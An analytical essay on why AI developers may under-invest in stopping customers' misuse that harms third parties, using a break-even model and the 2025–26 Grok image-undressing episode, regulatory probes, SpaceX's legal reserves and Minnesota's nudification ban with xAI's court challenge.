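# When AI customers harm other people: developers' incentives to stop misuse

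## Why a customer's misuse may cost the developer little

Companies that develop AI models earn money by selling access to them, and some paying customers use the models to harm other people. They imitate a relative's voice to ask for money, write scam messages, or turn an ordinary photograph into pornography. A man who had known Jessica Guistolise of Minnesota for years took photographs from her private Facebook page and used an AI site called DeepSwap to make sexual images of her, according to Newsio's *5 takeaways from CNBC's investigation into 'nudify' apps and sites* (2025). He did this to about 80 women in all, including her. The Minnesota Legislature's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos* reports her testimony to a House committee that she was afraid to leave her house for weeks. She had to tell her employer about the images, and she will have to tell any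 future employer too. DeepSwap received whatever the man paid, while the harm fell on Guistolise, who was not its customer.

Guistolise is a third party, a person who is harmed by some use of a model but is neither its developer nor its user. The man's conduct was misuse, a user's deliberate use of a model to harm others. Misuse differs from a model's own error in that the user supplies the harmful aim, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the distinction, and the system may follow its instructions perfectly. This kind of misuse is called nudification, the use of AI to alter a photograph so that a clothed person appears undressed. It produces non-consensual intimate imagery, which is sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Economists would call Guistolise's loss an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people outside the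 transaction and is not included in its price.

A developer loses subscribers if its chatbot keeps giving wrong answers, and loses its own secrets if its servers leak, so it has reason to prevent both without being forced. An outsider harmed by the product can't respond by cancelling a subscription. This suggests that developers fix failures that hurt them or their users faster than failures that hurt outsiders, which can be checked against cases.

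### The market failure

The standard account of the problem comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that drew on more than 100 experts. They list market failures among four kinds of difficulty in managing AI risks. They argue that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. For example, if someone uses an AI system to create intimate images of people without their consent, the victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the product's development costs. Competition further weakens the incentive, since a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues also consider legal responsibility unsettled, because it is spread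 over the model's developer, the builder of the application, the company that deploys it and the user. They qualify these claims with "may", and they use the imagery case as an illustration, without measuring how much less any company spent on safety as a result.

Economic models suggest that firms do too little to prevent harm that falls partly on others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models many firms that deploy AI and decide how much to spend on checking its output. Each firm spends until another dollar of checking would save it less than a dollar, but it counts only a fraction of the damage that unchecked output does to society. A planner acting for everyone would count all of it, so the firms check too little. The fraction falls towards zero where liability is weak or the harm is spread across many people. In the model of *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm that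 fears security breaches and so deploys less AI can still deploy more than is best for society, because outsiders bear part of the loss.

There is less evidence on actual companies. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings in which companies must warn US investors of material risks, to see whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident or did so afterwards. Companies had named the risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, and 58% of incidents of fraud and manipulation, the category closest to misuse, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues explain the omissions for fraud by saying that the harm falls on the victims of the scam and rarely reaches the company. They add that companies which had not warned of fraud beforehand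 were more likely than usual to start doing so after an incident (25%, against 9% across all types), as if they saw the risk as their own only once they came under pressure.

This fits the claim, but the nine-point gap between fraud and system failures is modest, and warning investors about a harm is different from fixing it. The sample also leaves out privately held developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is most exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them. The experts ranked users and the affected public as most exposed, and developers and governments as most responsible for addressing the risks. That is also a mismatch of incentives, but it groups paying users with outsiders, and the claim depends on separating the two.

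### When a restriction pays

A restriction is any step by a developer that stops or limits a use: a filter, a paywall, an account ban, a refusal to sell. Leaving conscience aside, a developer gains by restricting when

*sH > M + F + L*

In words, a restriction benefits the developer only if the share of the prevented harm that the developer would have borne exceeds everything the restriction costs it. The table gives each term an invented monthly value.

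| Term | Meaning | Invented value per month |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | harm to third parties that the restriction stops on this developer's product | $50 million |
| *s* | share of harm paid: the fraction of *H* that returns to the developer as damages, fines or lost business | unknown |
| *M* | revenue from misusers | $200,000 |
| *F* | cost of building and running the filter | $100,000 |
| *L* | revenue lost from legitimate customers | $100,000 |

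The imaginary developer has one million subscribers who pay $10 a month. Two per cent of them, or 20,000 people, are misusers, so *M* is $200,000. Each misuser does $2,500 of harm a month, which makes *H* $50 million. *L* is included because safety filters sometimes block legitimate requests. These mistakes are called false refusals, and some customers who meet enough of them will leave.

Restricting therefore costs the developer $400,000 a month and spares other people $50 million in harm. The break-even value of *s* is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.8%. If the developer bears less than that share of the harm, it makes more money by letting the misuse continue, even though the harm is 125 times the cost of stopping it.

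Even a threshold of 0.8% may be hard to clear, because a victim must find out that the images exist, identify the tool, sue and win before any of the harm returns to the developer as damages. If one victim in fifty does this and recovers two fifths of her loss, *s* is exactly 0.8% and the developer has no financial reason to prefer either course. Tracing the images to the tool matters most here. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a cost can return only to an actor whom someone can connect with the harm, and a fake photograph does not usually come with the name of the program that made it.

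The break-even share also depends on the number of misusers. If there are 2,000 instead of 20,000, *M* falls to $20,000 and *H* to $5 million, but the filter costs as much as before and annoys as many legitimate customers, so the break-even share rises to 4.4%. A developer can therefore have less reason to restrict rare misuse than common misuse, even when each victim suffers just as much.

The rule requires a dollar figure for weeks of being afraid to leave the house, which no developer or court can estimate precisely. It also counts a misuser as worth $10 a month, but a company competing for market share may value users well above their fees because they add to the growth figures it shows investors. Developers also have to estimate *s* in advance, and they can get it wrong.

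### Misusers who go elsewhere

Suppose next that 80% of the misuse moves to other tools once the filter is in place. This movement is called displacement. It cuts the benefit to society from $50 million to $10 million a month, because $40 million of harm continues through other tools. The developer's own calculation does not change, because courts, regulators and customers hold it to account for what people do with its product, and that harm still falls by the full $50 million.

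So the developer's interest can differ from the public's in either direction. If *s* is 0.1%, the developer does not restrict the misuse, even if no misuser would have gone elsewhere and the filter would have spared people the whole $50 million. If *s* is 5%, the developer restricts it, even if every misuser finds another site by the evening and no victim benefits.

Displacement also gives developers a familiar excuse, that someone else would sell the service anyway. The excuse is weak with the invented numbers, because the filter is worth having as long as displacement stays below 99.2%, even if the developer's entire $400,000 counts as a loss to society. The excuse is stronger when each misuser does less harm and the alternatives are better. The quality of the alternatives affects uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with other available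 means. Where a free tool works equally well, one developer's model adds little uplift, and most determined misusers would probably switch to the tool.

A similar problem arises in taxation. Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines taxes that would make AI companies pay for the costs they impose on others. One drawback it identifies is leakage, where a company responds to a tax by moving its computing to a place without one. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes suit harms to people's rights, such as the loss of privacy, which is close to what happened to Guistolise.

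### What can raise the share of harm paid

Several kinds of pressure can push *s* above the break-even point.

- Damages return harm to the developer through the courts. In July 2026 new plaintiffs joined a class action against SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, and the image-model company Stability AI; according to Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, they allege that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. An award deters less when the defendant is judgment-proof, that is, unable to pay it. Legislators could also lower *s*: *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a proposal to protect participating developers from tort claims over their users' misuse.
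- Fines do not depend on a victim who can afford a lawyer. Allmendinger and colleagues list the European ceilings: 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million under Britain's online safety regulator, 6% for very large platforms in the EU, and 7% or €35 million for practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. In the United States, a federal judge in September 2026 again refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI-made fake nudes, as Longworth (2026), in *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI*, reported.
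- An app store or a country that shuts the product out takes away legitimate customers along with the misusers. Online platforms can do something similar, and New Jersey 101.5 names X, Discord, Google and YouTube among the companies that have banned the nudification app ClothOff.
- Payment companies can refuse to handle a developer's transactions, which threatens all of its revenue at once.
- Business customers may not want their own names near a scandal, and they can take large contracts elsewhere.
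- Staff who object can protest or resign, and skilled researchers are expensive to replace.

These sums can be far larger than what misusers pay. A country that supplied 5% of the imaginary developer's subscribers would be worth $500,000 a month, more than the whole cost of the restriction. A fine of 6% of its $120 million yearly revenue would be $7.2 million, while a year of restricting would cost $4.8 million, so the fine alone would justify the restriction only if the developer expected it in at least two years out of three. Most of these pressures also depend more on publicity than on harm, so *s* would probably stay near zero for long periods and then jump when a story breaks.

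Of the groups listed, only business customers have had their influence modelled in detail. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a provider that sells an AI model to several competing firms. When something goes wrong, the firms lose reputation and face penalties, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the provider gains from safety even though nobody holds it liable. But the firms keep part of that gain when they bargain over the fee, so the provider may still invest too little in safety. In this analysis, injuries to outsiders affect the provider's incentives only if they lead to losses for one of the firms.

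### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this depends on the developer still being able to restrict a use after release. The developer of a hosted model, such as Grok, can do so because the model runs on computers the developer controls and every request passes through them. The developer can log or filter requests, close accounts, or change the model overnight.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Users can also copy and modify it, which Bengio and colleagues note makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. A misuser who downloads the model for free pays no subscription, so *M* may be zero. *s* is also likely to be small, because no account or log connects the harm with the model. After release, no amount spent on *F* can recall the files, so the developer's best chance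 to prevent misuse comes earlier, when it chooses what the model learns. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring some dangerous abilities, including generating sexual images of children.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* defends open models. It argues that the filters on closed models are easy to get around, so determined adversaries already have the capabilities, and that openness mainly helps the many outside researchers who look for flaws and build defences. That may well be right about skilled attackers. It is less persuasive about a man with a grudge and a folder of Facebook photographs, who may give up at the first refusal, and examples of experts defeating a filter cannot show how many ordinary customers would. Open models also make displacement harder to stop. A misuser turned away by one hosted service can go to another,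 and pressure may close that one too, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

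## Grok and the undressing of people in photographs

Grok is a hosted model, so its maker could restrict it at any time. In the winter of 2025–26 that maker was xAI (now SpaceXAI), which also owned X, the social network where a public Grok account answers users' requests. The same company ran the model, held its users' accounts and published the results. Even so, the company took 16 days after launching an image-editing feature on X to block its use for undressing real people, and tried charging for the feature in the meantime.

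### From launch to block

X introduced the feature on 29 December 2025, The Independent reported. Users could ask the Grok account to alter a photograph of a real person, and a prompt as short as "remove her clothes" was enough, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The account then posted the altered picture publicly on X. xAI had been encouraging this kind of use for months. In August, it gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot.

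Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls the company, posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Some of the women in the pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reported that many victims said X never answered their reports and the images stayed online.

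Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January a post from the Grok account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs. The post appeared under a chatbot's name, so it is poor evidence of what anyone at the company had decided. Three days later, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in X's history. Bier did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed to the surge.

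On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that no one, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

### Two counts of the images

The New York Times (Conger et al.) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted.

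| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| All Grok images in the period | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January |
| Method | AI-assisted classification | one AI model to find women, another to judge sexual content, then a manual check of a selection |
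| People counted | women, men and children | women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | at least 41% |
| Estimated total | about 3 million, including some 23,000 of children | at least 1.8 million |

The Center classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X. With a sample of that size, chance alone would move the estimate of three million sexualised images by only about 1% in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on just 101 images, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

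Misclassification is a bigger worry than chance. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics had earlier analysed more than 20,000 Grok images. Kapoor reports that the group found people in "minimal attire" in more than half of them and judged 2% of those people to be minors, which implies roughly twice the Center's share. A person in a synthetic picture has no actual age to check, so two careful teams can easily disagree about who counts as a minor.

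The two totals differ by 1.2 million mainly because they cover different people. The Center's three million included almost two million images of women, according to The Independent, which is close to the Times's minimum of 1.8 million. Most of the other million presumably show men, since putting men in bikinis was a popular joke at the time. TechSpot quotes a user's post about it from 4 January. The Center's period also began two days earlier, and the Times chose a cautious estimate, which can explain the rest of the gap.

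Neither count measures consent. The Center classed an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's picture of himself would qualify, and so would a picture of someone who doesn't exist. Three million is not the number of victims, both because some images may have no victim and because one woman could appear in hundreds of them. But both counts leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Musk said at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). His statement does not contradict the Center's estimate, because the Center also counted children in underwear or swimwear.

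Even with these reservations, Grok produced far more sexualised images than the sites that already specialised in them. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, examined 24 hours of the Grok account's output in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. Nolan reports that the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. The forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

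Tools for undressing people existed before Grok, and anyone determined could find one, but the jump in volume suggests that most of the people who used Grok this way had not been regular customers of those tools. They used it because the button was in front of them, was free and gave them an audience. They would probably give up if the button disappeared, so a restriction on X should have prevented a good deal of harm, with only a minority moving to other sites. The evidence is indirect, however, because Oh could count what websites displayed but not what users of private nudification apps kept on their phones.

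### The paywall

X first restricted who could use the model, without changing the model itself. Nolan notes that most users lost access, and Conger and colleagues say that the number of images fell significantly, though they do not say by how much. This helped people whose photographs were on X. The restriction probably cost the company little to build, because X already charged subscribers.

The company justified the paywall by saying that it keeps anonymous users from abusing the tool. Subscribers have card details on file, so X or the police can trace them more easily after a complaint. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that this was unconvincing. False details and temporary payment methods are easy to get, and identification helps only after the image exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, found explicit images of herself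 on X, including some that she said depicted her as a minor. She said that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. Hers is a single, unusually prominent case, but it suggests that a card on file deters few people unless they expect somebody to act on it.

According to Nolan, the British prime minister's spokesperson objected that X had merely made the production of unlawful images "a premium service". Under the break-even rule, a developer gives up *M*, the revenue from misusers, when it installs a filter, but collects that revenue when it installs a paywall. The misusers who remain behind the paywall all pay, so a later ban on their conduct will cost the developer more than it would have before.

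St. Clair was probably wrong to call the paywall "a money grab". If 100,000 people had subscribed just to keep undressing strangers, at the $8 a month that St. Clair paid for verified status, they would have brought in $800,000 a month. SpaceX, which took over xAI and X in February 2026, averaged more than $1.5 billion a month in revenue in 2025, counting those two companies. The attention the feature drew was probably worth more to X than the fees, and a paywall gives up much of it, since most of the people making images were using the feature for free.

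The paywall also didn't cover the web version of Grok, which went on producing graphic sexual images for free, as Futurism noted, citing Wired. A user who did not want to pay could therefore switch to another xAI product, displacing the misuse within the same company. Images made on the website did not automatically appear on X, which spared the people in them some exposure and the company some of the outcry.

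xAI and X placed the responsibility on users. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. An X spokesperson told reporters that the company removes illegal material, permanently suspends accounts and works with governments and police where necessary, according to TechSpot. The spokesperson gave no number of suspensions, and Nolan found it unclear how X would hold anyone to account. When Nolan asked xAI for comment, the company sent an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies."

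The comparison with uploading is weak because someone who uploads an illegal image already has it, whereas many of these images would never have existed without Grok. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence similarly told Fortune magazine that, for the first time, the platform itself was producing non-consensual pornography at scale. This was misuse because the users supplied the harmful aim, but that does not mean the company had no part in it.

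### Where the block stopped

On 14 January, X announced two measures. It said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for all users everywhere. It also said that it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes through Grok on X, but only in places where such images are illegal. Both measures applied to X, and the company made no promises in the announcement about Grok's separate app and website.

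About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account had mostly stopped responding to requests to put women in bikinis, but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and the website still let users make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also mentions reports that the app still undressed real people.

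Later tests found that the filters were failing too. In February Reuters reported that Grok was producing sexualised images of people even when the user had told it that the subjects did not consent. In April NBC News found that Grok was still producing such images publicly, including some of actors and pop stars. Reuters concluded that the curbs seemed to have reduced the number of images but not stopped them. Tests like these can't measure how often a filter fails. To know how much harm remained, someone would have to repeat the January counts and find a way to include the app.

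The company probably restricted the Grok account first for two reasons. Images posted on X were public, so journalists and victims could see and count them. The law also gave regulators more power over X than over a standalone chatbot. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has said current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots that produce sexual deepfakes. The same amount of harm was therefore more likely to have consequences for the company if it happened on X. A private image made in the app can still be sent to a woman's employer, but it adds little to *s*, the share of harm that the developer bears.

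### Which pressures came before the block

By mid-January X was facing pressure from regulators and legislators, as well as national blocks. The dates below come from Nolan, Kapoor, Ofcom, the European Commission and RTTNews.

| January 2026 | Outside pressure | X's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom asks X to explain itself by 9 January | |
| 8 | European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | |
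| 9 | Three US senators have urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps | Limits image tools to paying subscribers |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation | Announces the block for all users |
| 26 | European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

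The company introduced the paywall around the day of Ofcom's deadline. It imposed the full block after two countries had blocked access to Grok, and hours after California's announcement. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had also said he was open to banning X. All this happened within ten days, so the dates don't show which pressure made the company act, and some people inside it may simply have been appalled.

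No regulator had fined X over the images by 14 January, and no court had awarded damages for them. But the company had already lost access to two markets and risked losing more. SpaceX's draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in April, warned that inquiries into the images could lead to lawsuits, liability and government action, including "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". A company has to list such risks whether or not it expects them. Still, a national block takes effect at once, so it can outweigh *M* and *L* long before a regulator imposes any fine.

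The senators' request could have had a similar effect, because removal from the app stores would have applied to the standalone app, which X's own restrictions did not cover. But the request was only a public appeal, so Apple and Google were free to ignore it.

### Investigations without a decision

The formal investigations have moved much more slowly. Ofcom called the January block a "welcome development" but kept its case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok over the following weeks, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

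In October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the case. It had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X under certain conditions. X changed its systems as soon as Ofcom raised the matter, and Ofcom then set aside its inquiry into children's access to harmful content. The case now focuses on whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate images made without consent. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its legal duties. But according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was still gathering evidence and had not issued the provisional notice that must come before a final decision.

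If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases of continuing failure, it can also ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. The European Commission is mainly investigating whether X did this properly for Grok before adding its functions to the site (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report first.

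In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) examines X's three annual risk reports and finds that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. A platform that can choose which services its risk reports cover can leave out the riskiest one.

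On 3 December, more than ten months after the investigation began, Vergnolle still described its outcome as undecided. She adds that the US administration has been pressing European regulators to enforce the Act less strictly. That pressure lowers *s*, because a company will give less weight to a fine that it expects politicians to negotiate away.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission also began a probe in February, and Reuters reported that investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California were continuing in April. French prosecutors are examining several allegations, including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, and Musk ignored their summons for questioning in April. Vergnolle also cites a Le Monde report that the prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. They have not proved this, but if they are right, the conduct would be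 worse than an ordinary externality, because the company would have been gaining from the scandal itself as well as neglecting the harm to others.

Legislators have begun to prohibit such tools directly. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) report. Because the ban applies to AI systems rather than to platforms, it should cover standalone apps. But national authorities have to enforce it, and 81 members of the European Parliament have complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for doing so. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not yet enforced its existing law. In the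 United States, xAI is fighting Minnesota's ban on similar tools in court.

### What the images may have cost the company

In May 2026, SpaceX filed a prospectus for its planned public share sale and had to tell investors how much it had set aside for legal claims. The sum was $530 million as of December 2025, partly to cover complaints that Grok had created sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

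If the entire reserve were for the images in the Center's count, dividing $530 million by three million would give a rough upper estimate of about $177 an image. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, so the reserve equals 2.8% of that year's revenue, or about ten days' worth. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company recalculated its past accounts as if X and xAI had already belonged to it.

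The amount for the images is lower, perhaps much lower. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) also lists privacy claims, patent disputes and cases about content moderation that SpaceX was facing. The reserve was dated the end of December, when the editing feature was only days old, so much of the money was probably for older disputes. Accountants can use later information until they finish a year's books, which may be why the reserve included complaints about Grok.

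By August the amount had fallen to $354 million, or $118 an image on the same assumption, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The fall alone does not show that the images had become less expensive, because SpaceX may have paid some claims or become more optimistic about others.

The $177 is a ceiling only on the legal losses that SpaceX already considered probable and could estimate. The reserve excludes claims that SpaceX thought it would win and fines too uncertain to estimate, which could be much larger. If Ofcom could count all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the widest possible reading of its powers, the maximum fine would be about $1.9 billion. The EU's ceiling of 6% would add $1.1 billion on the same reading. The reserve also excludes sales lost in Indonesia and Malaysia, and revenue lost from any advertisers who left.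 SpaceX acknowledges in the prospectus that offensive content can shrink X's audience and damage its brand, although Bier was celebrating record engagement in the first week of January.

The 2.8% doesn't measure *s* either. *s* is what the company pays divided by the harm that victims suffered, and nobody has estimated that harm in dollars. If the average image did $1,000 of harm, a reserve devoted entirely to the images would cover about 18% of it. At $10,000 an image, it would cover less than 2%. Courts might also distribute the money unevenly. Pfefferkorn told Fortune that the laws on child sexual abuse material pose the greatest liability risk. If every dollar went to claims over the 23,000 or so images of apparent children, the company would pay about $23,000 for each of those and nothing for the rest. Victims have sued, but the reserve is only the company's forecast of what it may have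 to pay them.

The reserve can be compared with *F*, the cost of a filter. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter of that year. Hiring ten more people at $1 million each would have cost xAI $10 million a year, or about 2% of the reserve. If the images account for at least 2% of the reserve, and the larger team would have prevented them, the hiring would have paid for itself even without counting fines or national blocks.

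So the cost of building a filter is a poor explanation for the missing safeguards. Vergnolle blames a pursuit of speed, edginess and market value, which implies that the company expected a stricter Grok to attract fewer people. The company may also have badly underestimated *s*. X's risk reports support the second explanation, since a company that never assesses a product as a risk is unlikely to budget for claims against it. SpaceX did describe the risk once it had to tell investors, warning in the May prospectus that Spicy Mode, which Grok still offered, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation.

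## Minnesota's penalty on providers of undressing tools

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 sets a civil penalty of up to $500,000 each time a company lets users undress real people in photographs. The law fixes the maximum in advance, whereas SpaceX had to guess what courts might award when it set money aside. Minnesota was the first US state to ban such tools outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. That October, a federal appeals court put the ban on hold at xAI's request, and no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional.

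### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user "access, download, or use" it to nudify an image or video, and from nudifying one on the user's behalf. Nobody may advertise such a service. The ban does not apply to the user who uploads the photograph.

An image counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part that did not appear in the original picture of an identifiable person, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person. The law uses the state criminal code's definition of an intimate part, which includes the inner thigh as well as the genital area, groin, buttocks and breast, as Masnick (2026) points out in *Judge*. Mike Masnick writes for the technology site Techdirt and is one of the law's main critics.

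The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill," so Photoshop's maker faces no penalty when someone uses the program to alter a photograph by hand. The law targets tools that do the work from a short prompt. That focus fits what happened on X in January, when the number of images jumped because a button made them easy to create.

Legislators left out three conditions that similar laws often contain. A provider can be liable even if the person in the picture never objected. It can also be liable without knowing about the image or intending it, which lawyers call strict liability. And the law has no safe harbour, a rule that excuses providers that have taken specified precautions.

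The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". The money pays for grants to organisations that help victims of crime. The people depicted can also sue the provider for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

### What the penalty does to the developer's sums

The imaginary developer gave up $400,000 a month by restricting misuse. A single maximum penalty each month would cost it more, regardless of how much harm the images did. Penalties add up across uses, so the maximum for 100,000 unlawful uses is $50 billion, about 2.7 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The images that Grok made in January cannot count towards such a total, because the law covers only claims that arise from 1 August onwards.

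But $500,000 is the maximum, and the attorney general can seek a penalty only after learning of a violation. A penalty that looks absurdly large for one image can be about right if most images go undetected. Megan Hurley, another target of the man who made the images of Guistolise, told legislators that she missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt. Suppose that the average image does $10,000 of harm and that the attorney general discovers one in fifty. A $500,000 penalty for that one image then equals the harm done by all fifty, so *s*, the share of harm paid, is 100%.

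However, the violations may all be discovered at once. A hosted service usually keeps records, and one demand for them could expose every violation since August. The developer might then owe $500,000 for every image instead of for one in fifty, which would be fifty times the harm. It could pay nothing for years and then owe more than its revenue.

The victims' right to sue changes the sums less. In the earlier example, one victim in fifty won her case and recovered two fifths of her loss, which put *s* at the break-even point of 0.8%. If she instead recovers three times her loss, *s* rises to 6%. More than half of victims do not know who made the images, according to testimony cited in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Under the new law, a victim can sue the company behind the tool instead, although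 she still has to work out which tool it was.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and two days later it asked for an emergency order to stop enforcement. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. Frank (2026), in *Order*, reasoned that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill.

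On 4 September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. To get one, xAI had to show, among other things, that it would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money awarded later could not repair. Frank found that xAI had not shown this, and again pointed to the delay. He added that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

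The September ruling left the constitutional question open (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). Frank called the issues "complex" and deferred them to a later stage (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). Masnick objected that losing free-speech rights should count as irreparable harm, however late a company sues. But a recent decision by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, supported the state by requiring a separate showing of irreparable harm even in First Amendment cases.

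xAI appealed the same day. Frank would not suspend the law during the appeal either, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported. But on 2 October the Eighth Circuit did, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may doubt that the law is constitutional, or they may only have disagreed with Frank about the harm to xAI.

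It is also unclear whom the order protects. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but in July xAI asked the court to bar enforcement only against itself. If the Eighth Circuit granted only that, the penalty still applies to every other provider.

The federal government has partly taken xAI's side. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. Gizmodo reports that the department also warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the industry. The department did not ask the judge to grant the injunction.

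### Speech or a tool

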